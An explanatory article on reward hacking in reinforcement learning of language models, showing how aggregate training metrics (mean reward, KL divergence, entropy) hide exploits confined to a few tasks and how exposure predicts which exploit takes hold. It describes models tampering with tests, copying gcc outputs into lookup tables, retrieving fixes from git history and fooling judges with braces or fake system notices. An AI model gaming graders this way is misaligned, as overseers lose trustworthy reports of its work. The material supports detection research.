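# Reward hacks confined to a few tasks and hidden by aggregate training metrics

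## How reinforcement learning runs are graded and monitored

During reinforcement learning, a language model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Tasks that share a setup and a grader form an environment. Suppose a run has 200 environments, and the graders work in all but one, a coding environment where the model can make the tests pass without fixing the program. The model may learn that trick thoroughly while learning to do the work honestly everywhere else, and the charts the laboratory watches may barely differ from those of a run without the hack.

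Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe a run of about this size in *Avalon-M1*. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 147 environments containing about 2.2 million tasks in total. During the run, they merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories for faults ranging from leaked answers to crashed sessions. Code review had missed many kinds of fault, which they found only from the model's behavior during training.

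### From prompt to update

Each training step starts with a batch of prompts, and the model produces several rollouts for each prompt. A rollout is one complete response or, if the task needs tools, one complete episode of work. The rollouts for the same prompt form a rollout group. Batch sizes vary widely. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on 32 prompts per step with 8 rollouts each, or 256 rollouts. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 rollouts for each of 512 prompts, or 8,192 rollouts.

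A grader then turns each rollout into a number. For mathematics, a simple rule can be enough. Yu and colleagues gave 1 when the final answer matched the reference answer and −1 when it did not. Coding environments run tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual way to build one, in which the builder takes a reported bug and its fix from a public repository, resets the repository to a point before the fix, and grades the model's patch with hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. When no rule or test is adequate, the grader is a model, either a reward model trained to predict human preferences or a language model acting as a judge. Zarov and colleagues used one judge, GLM 5.2, for the tasks with a written scoring rubric.

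The score alone does not settle how strongly to change the model. One common method for that is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO compares each rollout with the others in its group, and the result is the rollout's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the grader accepts two rollouts in a group of eight and rejects six, with rewards of 1 and 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.463 (dividing by seven instead of eight, the convention behind the formula that Lyu and colleagues give for groups of this size). Each accepted rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.463 = 1.62, and each rejected one has −0.54. If one accepted rollout fixed the bug and the other tampered with the tests, both still have an advantage of 1.62, because the formula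 uses only the scores.

The algorithm assigns this advantage to every token of the rollout, then makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable. In a long coding episode, the commands that altered the test file therefore receive the same advantage as any honest debugging around them. GRPO limits the size of each update by clipping. Once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction, usually 20%, the objective stops pushing it further in that direction until the model has produced new rollouts. Yu and colleagues calculate that a rare token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 under this limit, so uncommon behaviour has to grow through repeated reinforcement.

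An accepted rollout has more influence on the update when fewer others in its group are accepted, which affects where exploits start. When every rollout in a group has the same score, every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the update. How often this happens depends on the pass rate, the share of rollouts that the grader accepts, honest or not. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) gives the probability as q^G + (1 − q)^G for a group of G rollouts that each pass with probability q. With eight rollouts, this is 43% at a pass rate of 10% and 66% at 5%.

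Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for part of an open-source training library, describes an option to leave out the formula's division by the standard deviation, because that division can bias training according to the difficulty of the question. With this option, the advantages in the example would be 0.75 and −0.25.

### The reward and the result wanted

A reward hack, or exploit, is behaviour that earns reward through a flaw in the grader without doing the intended task. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish the true objective, which nobody observes directly, from the proxy reward that training optimises. Hacking begins when optimisation shifts the model towards outputs that do well on the proxy but worse on the objective.

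A model can score highly without doing the intended task. In one environment in *Avalon-M1*, the task was to write a C compiler. By design, the model's workspace contained the public test programs and gcc, an existing compiler. In one session the model ran gcc on the public programs and stored the outputs in a lookup table. To guard against such tables, the environment graded again on altered copies of the programs, but the alterations only renamed identifiers and changed whitespace, and the table ignored both. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest compiler scored 289.

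Wang and colleagues report that Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking more strictly, as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that lowers expected performance on the true objective. Applied to a whole run, this definition would miss the example of the 200 environments, because expected performance across all tasks can easily rise when the model cheats in one environment and makes honest progress in the other 199. For exploits this narrow, the definition has to be based on what the model does on the affected tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* defines reward hacking as high reward without completing the intended task, which allows for that.

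*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed reward signals from environments that leave a way around the task even though the scoring is reasonable, but describes the boundary between them as fuzzy. The term exploit covers both, and Zarov and colleagues found many of each. In an environment that asked for an interpreter for WebAssembly, a binary code format, a program that printed "error" for every input received 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. In SWE-Gym, an open collection of bug-fixing tasks, the flaw was in the repository. Its version history still contained the official fix, which one command could reach.

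To measure the gap between the reward a model earns and how well it does the task, a laboratory needs an audit grader, a check that is more trustworthy than the training grader and never supplies the reward. Lyu and colleagues ran a rule-based answer checker alongside the language-model judge that supplied the training reward. They counted a response as exploitation only if it matched a known cheating pattern, the judge accepted it and the checker marked it wrong. The checker agreed with a blind manual audit on 195 of 200 responses. An audit grader is easy to build for these problems because they all have whole-number answers, but an equally reliable one for open-ended software work is probably much harder to build.

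### Three curves and what they average

Each training step produces hundreds or thousands of rollouts, too many for anyone to read, so engineers monitor a run by plotting metrics that have one value per step. They usually plot mean reward, KL divergence from a reference model, and policy entropy.

Mean reward is the average of the grader's scores over all the rollouts in a step, whichever environments they came from. The library that Hugging Face documents also plots each reward function separately, but it lists no metric for individual environments or tasks. Yu and colleagues treat reward as one of the crucial indicators of a run's health, but they found that the final reward on the training problems often had little relation to accuracy on held-out ones, which they attributed to overfitting. Their grader was a plain answer-matching rule, so the reward curve can mislead even when nobody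 suspects cheating.

KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. It is the expected logarithm of the current model's probability divided by the reference model's, over text that the current model writes. Trainers estimate it token by token. *DeepSeekMath* uses the estimate ρ − ln ρ − 1, where ρ is the reference model's probability of a token divided by the current model's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. A token whose probability has risen from 0.25 to 0.5 has ρ = 0.5 and contributes 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19. The curve shows the average of these values over the generated responses.

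The meaning of that average depends on the reference model. In the iterative version of GRPO, Shao and colleagues replace the reference model with the current model at the start of each round, so the divergence measures only the movement since the last replacement. Many runs have no KL curve. Yu and colleagues dropped the KL penalty from their objective, arguing that a model learning long chains of reasoning may move far from its starting point anyway. Hugging Face's library records the divergence only when the penalty's weight is nonzero, and the default is zero.

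Policy entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. At one position it is −Σ p ln p, summed over the vocabulary. It equals 0.69 when two tokens each have a probability of 50%, and 0.06 when one has 99% and another 1%. Engineers watch for both extremes. According to Yu and colleagues, very low entropy means that the model has stopped exploring, and very high entropy often goes with gibberish and repetition.

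Definitions of the entropy curve differ in how they average over tokens. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) averages within each response and then across responses, so every response to a prompt counts equally. Hugging Face describes an average over token predictions across the responses, which suggests that all tokens are pooled and longer responses count more. The difference matters for exploits that shorten the answer, such as a lone bracket that a judge accepts as correct. If one response has 10 tokens and another has 990, the short one gets half the weight when averaging by response but only 1% when averaging by token.

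All of these are aggregate metrics, averaged over every rollout in a step, and none of them measures whether the model achieved the intended result. The reward comes from the same grader that wrongly accepts the exploit. KL divergence and entropy are computed from the model's probabilities, which also shift when the model learns legitimate solutions. An exploit in one environment also affects each average only in proportion to that environment's share of the rollouts or tokens.

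### Where an exploit stops, and how to divide the data

An exploit can stay within one environment because the flaw exists only there. For example, printing "error" earns points where most of the test cases expect an error, but would earn none from a mathematics grader. A flaw can also affect only some of the tasks in an environment. Zarov and colleagues found that in 519 of the 2,698 tasks (19%) in the MiMo coding environment, the repository the model worked in still had the finished implementation on a branch.

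Whether an exploit takes hold can depend on the type of prompt. Lyu and colleagues sorted mathematics problems by how often their starting model solved them in eight attempts, calling a problem hard at one or two successes and easy at five to seven. Before training, they planted known cheating patterns in the model so that it would occasionally produce each one. They then compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty. An exploit took hold in 7 of the runs on hard problems and in none of the runs on easy problems. A flaw in the judge can therefore be harmless on one kind of prompt and harmful on another, even when both are labeled "mathematics". Each run used only one kind of problem, so the experiment does not show whether an exploit that starts on hard prompts in a mixed run would stay confined to them.

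Where a hack works can also depend on the grader. In the same study, one judge, R1-Distill-Verifier, accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer on 63% of the audit problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model its developers built it from, accepted the brace on 13%. A third judge, xVerify, accepted none of the 14 planted strings on more than 0.4% of the problems. If one judge scores the rubric tasks in thirty environments, the same trick may work in all thirty but fail in a similar environment that grades answers by running tests.

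A stratum is any subset of rollouts that engineers measure separately, such as those from one environment, in one band of difficulty, or scored by one judge. A rollout belongs to several strata at once. One average can combine tasks with very different reward curves. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) tracked the reward on individual tasks over 20 passes through the training data and sorted the curves into six shapes: rising steadily, rising slowly, flat, near the ceiling throughout, near the floor throughout, and declining. Even per-task curves may not expose cheating, because the reward would presumably rise just as steadily on a task the model has learned to cheat on as on one it has learned to solve.

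Engineers can chart a stratum only if they can identify the tasks in it. They could plot the MiMo environment separately by using its name, but the name did not distinguish the 519 tasks with the leftover branch from the rest. A hidden stratum is a subset like this, in which an exploit is concentrated but which no recorded label identifies.

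## Why averages barely move when one task is exploited

The mean reward of a training step is a weighted average over strata. Let w be one stratum's share of the batch, m the mean reward inside it, and r the mean reward everywhere else:

mean = w × m + (1 − w) × r

Suppose one task makes up a fraction w of the batch. If the model learns an exploit that raises the average reward on that task by D, and rewards on the other tasks stay the same, the batch mean rises by wD. With rewards between 0 and 1, D cannot exceed 1. If the task makes up 0.5% of the batch, the exploit can raise the mean by at most 0.005, even if the model uses it every time.

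The mean also varies at random because each step draws different prompts, and some are harder than others. This noise is about s ÷ √n, where n is the number of prompts in the step and s is the standard deviation of the prompts' average rewards, each taken over that prompt's rollouts. The formula uses the number of prompts, rather than rollouts, because rollouts on the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

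### One exploited environment out of 200

Suppose the 200 environments in the opening example contribute equally, each step has 512 prompts, and s is 0.35 (all illustrative numbers). In one environment, the model learns to tamper with the tests, and its pass rate there rises from 0.2 to 1.0. This raises mean reward by 0.8 ÷ 200 = 0.004. The noise is 0.35 ÷ √512, or about 0.015, nearly four times as large, so the increase would not stand out to an engineer watching the curve. A typical step contains only two or three prompts from the exploited environment, and with random sampling about 8% of steps contain none.

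This result does not depend much on the assumed noise. With 16 rollouts per prompt, the step has 8,192 rollouts. Even if all of them were independent, at a pass rate of 50% the noise would be 0.5 ÷ √8192 = 0.0055, still larger than the shift. Rescaling the reward would not make the shift easier to detect, since scores of −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1 double both the shift and the noise.

Smoothing the curve helps only if little else is changing the mean. To make a shift of 0.004 twice as large as the noise, an engineer would have to compare the average of about 120 steps before the exploit with the average of about 120 steps after it. If legitimate learning adds 0.1 to the mean over 1,000 steps, it adds 0.012 between those two windows, three times the effect of the exploit. A bigger batch reduces the noise only slowly, and making the shift twice the noise in a single step would take about 31,000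 prompts, 60 times the current batch. Measuring the environment separately would show the full rise of 0.8, although that curve is noisy too because it averages so few prompts.

The proportions are realistic for a large run. Zarov and colleagues used 147 environments. If the batch were divided equally among them, each would supply 0.7% of it, and the same exploit in one environment would raise the mean by 0.005.

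### KL divergence, entropy and response length

Mean KL divergence also barely moves when one task is exploited. The examples below sum KL over the tokens in each response and report it in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Suppose 0.5% of the responses in a batch exploit the task and have a KL of 20 nats, while all others have 2. The mean rises from 2 to 0.005 × 20 + 0.995 × 2 = 2.09.

Twenty nats is a generous assumption, because it means the current model is about 485 million times as likely as the reference model to give the response. If the reference model already used a trick once in 100 attempts, the current model can use it every time with a KL divergence of only ln 100 = 4.6 nats. The mean would then rise from 2 to 2.013. The strings that Lyu and colleagues planted most heavily started at a rate of about 4%, so the minimum divergence for them is 3.2 nats.

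The KL curve is also noisy. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) points out that the variance of this total grows with the length of the response. If the group averages varied by 2 nats from prompt to prompt, the noise over 512 prompts would be 0.09 nats, as large as the rise from the 20-nat exploit.

An exploit's weight in the curve also depends on the length of the exploited responses. If they have 50 tokens and all others have 2,000, the exploit still makes up 0.5% of the responses but only 0.013% of the tokens, a share 40 times smaller. The table shows the 20-nat example under three ways of averaging.

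| Method of averaging | KL before | KL after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the tokens in each response, then average over responses | 2 | 2.09 | 4.5% |
| Average within each response, then over responses | 0.0010 | 0.0030 | 200% |
| Average over all tokens together | 0.00100 | 0.00105 | 5% |

With the second method, an engineer might well notice this exploit, because its 20 nats fall on only 50 tokens and the response counts as much as any other. Averaging over all tokens together gives such a short response less weight. For a 4.6-nat exploit, the average rises by 46% with the second method and about 1% with the third. This doesn't apply to an exploit that consists of a few commands inside a long coding episode, because that episode is about as long as the others.

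Entropy cannot fall below zero, which limits how much a small exploit can lower the average. Suppose ordinary tokens have an average entropy of 0.30 and the tokens of an exploited response average 0.01, because the model now gives them probabilities close to 1. Average entropy falls from 0.30 to 0.2986 if every response is weighted equally, and to 0.29996 if every token is. Legitimate learning can easily lower entropy by more than that, as the model assigns more probability to good solutions.

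The training loss can also be averaged over responses or over tokens, and the choice affects learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example with one response of 5 tokens and one of 10, in which the average loss is 2.35 when responses count equally and 2.2 when tokens do. *DAPO* averages over tokens so that tokens in long responses count as much as tokens in short ones. Under this rule, responses shorter than average contribute less to the update, as *HISPO* (2026) notes. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) finds neither rule fully satisfactory, because averaging over tokens lets a difference in length between good and bad responses change their relative influence, while averaging over responses ignores length altogether.

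A very short exploit can have little weight in a token-averaged curve and still receive enough reinforcement to spread. This can happen even when the loss is also averaged over tokens, which reduces the exploit's influence on the update. Lyu and colleagues used the token-level loss from *DAPO*, and exploits as short as a single brace still took hold.

For coding agents, metrics can also average over a third unit, the training sample. The system in *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) can split a rollout into several samples. Rollouts produced 2.41 samples on average, and only 36% stayed whole. A metric that averages over samples therefore gives a rollout with one sample less than half the weight of an average rollout. Some of the agents in that work searched the Git history for the official fix, which probably makes rollouts shorter. If every exploited rollout produced one sample and the others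 produced an average of 2.41, an exploit in 0.5% of rollouts would account for 0.2% of samples.

### Gains that hide losses

An exploit can also hide a real decline in the rest of the batch. Suppose one environment supplies 95% of the batch and another supplies 5%. The pass rate falls from 0.50 to 0.48 in the large environment, while cheating alone raises it from 0.20 to 1.00 in the small one. The average pass rate then rises from 0.485 to 0.506.

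- Before: 0.95 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.485
- After: 0.95 × 0.48 + 0.05 × 1.00 = 0.506

The model has become worse at 95% of its work and has stopped doing the other 5%, yet mean reward has risen by 0.021, which looks like modest progress. The exploit adds 0.040 to the mean, so the pass rate in the large environment could fall by up to 0.042 before the mean dropped below its starting point.

If one environment out of 200 is exploited, its gain can hide an average loss of only 0.004 across the other 199. More exploited environments can hide a larger loss, and ten would reproduce the example above.

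Real runs contain some faults that raise reward and others that lower it. Among the open environments that Zarov and colleagues used, SWE-rebench V2 returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, which could make cheating easier. R2E-Gym included problems with empty statements, and 982 tasks in TMax-15K lacked the reference programs they needed. These faults would more likely make honest success impossible. Mean reward combines both effects, so an unremarkable value is weak evidence that the graders are working.

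Information can also be lost within a single response when the grader adds up several scores. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how fixed weights give the same total to responses with very different strengths, and training then favours whichever component is easiest to raise. Because the total is the reward, the lost information affects what the model learns as well as what engineers can see.

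### A changing mix of tasks

The average can also change because each environment's share of the batch changes. In Simpson's paradox, a trend that holds in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose an easy environment and a hard one each supply half of the batch, with pass rates of 0.80 and 0.30. Later, the easy one supplies 70% of the batch, and the pass rates fall to 0.76 and 0.27. The mean rises from 0.55 to 0.613, even though the model has become worse in both environments.

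An engineer who knows the shares can separate the two causes exactly:

change in mean = Σ (average share × change in pass rate) + Σ (average pass rate × change in share)

Each average is of the earlier and later values, and each sum runs over all environments. In the example, the first sum is −0.036 because the model's own performance fell, and the second is +0.099 because the mix of tasks became easier, so the overall average rises. Conversely, a shift towards harder tasks can cancel the rise that an exploit would otherwise cause.

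The mix of training tasks changes for ordinary reasons. Some runs choose prompts based on the model's current pass rate, so the mix changes as the model improves. Repairs to the environments can also remove tasks or make unsolvable ones solvable, which can move mean reward without any change in the model.

Counting hacks directly has the same problem if the count pools all tasks. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a very small model on 64 multiplication problems with 100 possible answers each, so they could calculate every answer's probability exactly. Their grader accepted the correct answer and certain wrong ones. They considered an idealised form of training that makes accepted answers more common but leaves the proportion of hacks among them unchanged on each problem. The proportion across all problems still rose by 0.057.

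The reason is that problems with low pass rates had more hacks among their accepted answers, and training raised their weight in the total. Suppose the grader accepts 80% of answers on an easy problem, of which 5% are hacks, and 10% on a hard problem, of which half are hacks. Hacks make up 0.09 ÷ 0.90 = 10% of all accepted answers. If training raises both pass rates to 100% and leaves the two proportions alone, hacks make up 0.55 ÷ 2.00 = 27.5%. For this limit, Li and colleagues derive a general formula:

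rise in pooled share = −Cov(a, h) ÷ mean(a)

Here a is a problem's pass rate before training, h is the proportion of hacks among its accepted answers, and the covariance is taken across problems. When problems with low pass rates have a higher proportion of hacks, the covariance is negative and the pooled share rises. More of the total reward then goes to hacks, but this does not show that the model has shifted from honest solutions toward hacks on any problem. Li and colleagues therefore calculate the proportion on each problem and then average across problems.

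A pooled hack rate can also mislead when it combines different kinds of cheating, because a fall in one kind could hide a rise in another, as can happen with average reward. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) advises against using a single rate for mechanisms as different as exploiting a learned reward model, gaming visible tests and manipulating the execution environment.

### Good and bad changes in KL divergence

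KL divergence is never negative, so a harmful change in behaviour cannot cancel out a useful one, as it can in mean reward. But KL divergence does not distinguish harmful changes from useful ones. Suppose training raises the rate at which a model honestly fixes a certain kind of bug from 1% to 50% of attempts, with everything else keeping its relative proportions. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.99) = 1.61 nats. It is the same if training instead raises the rate of tampering with the tests from 1% to 50%.

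In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues criticize KL divergence for reducing many probability ratios to one number and treating every departure from the reference model alike, regardless of how it affects the quality of the work. They add that a model can exploit a weakness, such as a judge that rewards flattery, with very little effect on the total KL divergence, and that models often overfit a reward model badly even under strict KL limits. Their comparison of detection methods lists KL tracking as suitable for global shifts.

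A large divergence does not show that training has achieved anything, either. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) discusses a bound under which the improvement in true reward over the reference model cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence. This is only an upper limit, so a model with a large divergence may have gained nothing.

A small divergence also doesn't mean that a run is healthy. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, each accepted wrong answer worked on only one problem. Adding a KL penalty strong enough to keep hacks at their original proportion lowered the model's final accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. Without the penalty, the model moved further from its starting point and improved by doing so.

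### When an average is enough

Averages show an exploit clearly when it affects a large part of the batch. The next table extends the 200-environment example. It assumes 512 prompts per step and the same rise in pass rate, from 0.2 to 1.0, in every exploited environment.

| Exploited environments | Share of batch | Rise in mean reward | Rise ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.004 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.016 | 1.0 |
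| 8 | 4% | 0.032 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 10% | 0.080 | 5.2 |

When the exploited task makes up about 4% of the batch, a sudden rise begins to stand out in a single step. A gradual rise is harder to recognise at any of these shares because it looks like learning.

When one grader scores every task, an exploit can affect a large share of them from the start. In each run by Lyu and colleagues, one judge scored every prompt, and a successful exploit could fill most of the model's output. On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted only about 20% of responses during the first 10 steps. If a model switched entirely to a string that its judge accepts 63% of the time, mean reward would rise by about 0.4. With 32 prompts per step and the same s of 0.35, the noise is 0.06, so the rise would be easy to see. Runs in which an exploit took over and shortened the responses also finished sooner, in 2.7 hours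 compared with 5.5 to 7 for the others.

An exploit that began in a small group of tasks can also show up in averages once the model has already learned to use it elsewhere. At OpenAI, for example, a model's habit of mentioning goblins started in a small part of training and then spread.

Engineers can mistake even a large rise in mean reward for progress. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training runs on one or a few GPUs, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. An audit grader would expose such a case, but if engineers average its results over the whole batch, an exploit confined to a few tasks will barely move that average either.

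Li and colleagues show that training reward can fail to reflect large differences in accuracy even when the grader's flaws affect every problem. They compared two repairs to a faulty grader, both of which reduced the number of wrong answers it accepted by the same amount. Mean reward ended at 0.973 or higher with both repairs, but the model's true accuracy was higher with one than with the other, by 8 percentage points at the lower of two learning rates and by 38 points at the higher rate.

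## Why exploits begin on a few prompts

Reinforcement learning can strengthen an exploit only if the model produces it during training and the grader accepts it. The propensity of an exploit is the probability that the model produces it under normal sampling. Its false-positive rate is the probability that the grader accepts that kind of wrong response. Lyu and colleagues call the product of the two the exploit's exposure:

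exposure = propensity × false-positive rate

Suppose a model tampers with the tests in 1% of its rollouts and the grader accepts half of those. The exposure is 0.5%, so a step with 8,192 rollouts contains about 41 rewarded exploits. The model gets no reward from a flaw it never finds or a trick the grader always rejects.

Both factors can differ from prompt to prompt. In the MiMo coding environment, 19% of the tasks still had the finished implementation on a branch of the repository. Suppose the model looks for such a branch in 1% of its rollouts on every task and submits any implementation it finds. Exposure is then 1% on the tasks with the branch, zero on the others and 0.19% on average. The exploit can start only on the tasks with the branch, and the average understates how often it earns reward on them.

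Averaging the two factors separately can understate exposure even further. Suppose half the prompts are hard, and on these the model tries a trick in 10% of rollouts and the grader accepts half of those attempts. Both rates are zero on the easy prompts. The average propensity is then 5% and the average false-positive rate is 25%, so multiplying the averages gives an exposure of 1.25%. The true average exposure is 2.5%, and on the hard prompts it is 5%.

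Two models with similar ability to find exploits can begin a training run using them at very different rates. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI fine-tuned two models on examples of exploits and then tested them on 13 new types. When the prompt asked for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited the flaw in about 25% of cases, but Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%.

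### Predicting which exploit takes hold first

Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure, measured before training, predicts which flaw a model will exploit. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, seven language-model judges and 14 cheating patterns. The patterns included a lone brace, the words "Thought process:", an unsupported claim that the answer is correct, and a fake system notice. They measured each judge's false-positive rate for each pattern by submitting the pattern as the answer to 471 mathematics problems.

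The model almost never cheated in these ways on its own. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses matched any of the patterns, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 responses per step of 256 rollouts. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with cheating strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these doses across three starting models so that every pattern had each dose once. This separated the model's propensity to use a pattern from the judge's false-positive rate on it, which might otherwise be correlated if judges tend to accept the formats that the model favours.

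They then sampled each starting model 4,000 times on hard problems and 4,000 times on easy ones to measure the propensities, and recorded the exposures before training began. The 36 main runs were divided as follows:

- 24 runs combined four judges, two levels of difficulty and three starting models.
- 9 runs tested three further judges on hard problems.
- 3 runs used a model without planted patterns, also on hard problems.

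Each run lasted 300 steps, and the model answered a set of evaluation problems every ten steps. An exploit counted as having taken hold once its share of those answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two consecutive evaluations.

In all 12 runs where exploits took hold, the first to do so was the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs and the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 runs, it ranked first on neither factor.

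The false-positive rate was still a good predictor of which patterns would take hold at all. Given one pattern that took hold and one that did not from the 24 runs with the original four judges, exposure ranks the successful pattern higher 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the false-positive rate and 84.7% for propensity. The advantage of exposure is therefore clearest when several flaws are available at once and the goal is to predict which one the model will exploit first.

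A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether exploits would take hold. On a sample of ordinary responses, R1-Distill-Verifier was 97.9% accurate and the model it was built from was 93.3% accurate. Yet on hard problems, exploits took hold in all three runs with R1-Distill-Verifier and in only one of three with the original model. Ordinary responses almost never contain the strings that fool a judge, so accuracy on them is weak evidence of how the judge will treat those strings.

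Lyu and colleagues tested the product more directly in six further runs. In each, they planted only two patterns, one with the higher propensity and the other with the higher false-positive rate. The table shows one run for each of the three pairs.

| Pair | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Expected rewards per step | Took hold at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim of expert authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | 60 |
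| A | Claim that a proof exists | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| B | Lone brace | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | 40 |
| B | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | 50 |
| C | Claim that a proof exists | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 |
| C | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

The pattern with the higher exposure took hold first in all six runs. Predictions based on the false-positive rate alone would have been wrong for pairs A and B, and predictions based on propensity alone would have been wrong for pair C.

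### How many rewards an exploit needs

Lyu and colleagues explain these results by supposing that an exploit takes hold after earning a roughly fixed number of rewards. The pattern that collects rewards fastest then gets there first. In the main runs, the successful patterns had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before they took hold. Over the first exploit in each of the 12 runs, the fitted relationship was approximately:

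step at which the exploit takes hold = 281 ÷ (expected rewards per step)^1.03

The formula gives a wait of about 138 steps at two expected rewards per step and about 67 at four, so doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait. An exploit with low exposure may therefore never appear in a run of fixed length, even though the grader would accept it. In the main runs, no pattern took hold with fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per step.

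The number of rewards is only roughly fixed, since the largest count was more than three times the smallest. The successful patterns also earned rewards faster than expected from their starting exposure, because each reward made the pattern more common. In the six runs with two patterns, exploits took hold at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, all within the wide range Lyu and colleagues recorded in advance.

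The count probably would not apply to a run with much larger batches. With 8,192 rollouts per step instead of 256, an exploit with the same exposure receives 32 times as many rewards per step. But if the algorithm averages the update over the batch, each reward has 1/32 of the weight.

With other kinds of grader, models also find some flaws sooner than others. For example, when a judge scored responses against a written rubric, models learned to exploit its biases about tone and wording before its bias towards self-praise (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

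Starting exposure predicts the first exploit but not necessarily the one that dominates at the end. In three of the four runs with pairs A and B, the other planted pattern later replaced the first, because a response's advantage depends on the rest of its group. At the start, the judge accepted about 21% of responses, so a brace, accepted 69% of the time, did much better than average. Once most of the group consisted of braces, the average was close to 69%, and "Thought process:", accepted 86% of the time, did better than that. A pattern can take over in this way only if the model still produces it. In the remaining run, the model had stopped producing the claim that a proof exists, and the first exploit stayed.

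### What planting the patterns leaves open

Lyu and colleagues controlled propensity by planting the 14 patterns, but this also removed the hardest part of the prediction, because they knew every pattern in advance and had a detector for each. A laboratory auditing a real coding environment would have to guess which exploits to test for, and a more capable model might find one nobody had listed.

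The planted strings also made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, far more than such behaviour normally would. The runs with two patterns are more realistic in this respect, with the strings at only 3% to 3.8% of the examples. Lyu and colleagues note that that share is close to the 1% of cheating examples that made a hack resurface during reinforcement learning in earlier work.

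The 12 runs with exploitation share only three starting models, so they are not 12 independent tests. The later runs add six more starting models. When each of the nine is counted once, exposure predicted the right pattern for all nine, propensity for four and the false-positive rate for two. This is strong evidence for exposure, but only in a set-up where one small model answers mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

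### Why hard prompts favour exploits

Exposure counts how many rewards an exploit earns, but the effect of each reward depends on the rest of the rollout group. In a group of eight, let q be the share of rollouts that the grader accepts. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is q and the standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7). The advantage of an accepted rollout is therefore:

(1 − q) ÷ √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

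For a rejected rollout, it is −√(7q/(8(1 − q))). The table gives both values at three acceptance rates. The acceptance rate in a real group of eight must be a multiple of one eighth, so the rows for 20% and 65% represent typical groups on hard and easy prompts.

| Share of group accepted | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (one of eight) | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 20% | 1.87 | −0.47 |
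| 65% | 0.69 | −1.27 |

An accepted exploit gets 2.7 times as much advantage when 20% of responses to a problem are accepted as when 65% are. Lyu and colleagues measured acceptance rates close to these in the first ten steps of training. The vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones, and Lyu and colleagues calculate an advantage ratio of about 2.6. The judges accepted the same share of responses that matched a cheating pattern, 14.7%, on hard and easy problems. The overall acceptance rates differed because the model's other responses were right more often on easy problems.

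Failed attempts matter as well. On a hard prompt, most responses fail, so a rejected exploit loses little. On an easy prompt, it loses much more. Take a string that the judge accepts 63% of the time, as R1-Distill-Verifier did with the lone brace. Its average advantage at the two acceptance rates is:

- Hard: 0.63 × 1.87 − 0.37 × 0.47 = 1.00
- Easy: 0.63 × 0.69 − 0.37 × 1.27 = −0.04

The same string with the same false-positive rate becomes more common on hard prompts and very slightly less common on easy ones. In general, an exploit becomes more common only when the grader accepts it more often than the model's other responses to the same prompt. As the model gets better at a task, the grader accepts its honest responses more often, so the exploit has less of an advantage.

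This fits the finding that exploits took hold only on hard problems. Some patterns on easy problems had an exposure of up to 9.4 expected rewards per step, almost five times the lowest value at which an exploit took hold on hard problems, and still did not spread. Exposure alone would have predicted otherwise. Lyu and colleagues also tried a score that accounts for the competition:

propensity × (false-positive rate − q) ÷ √(q(1 − q))

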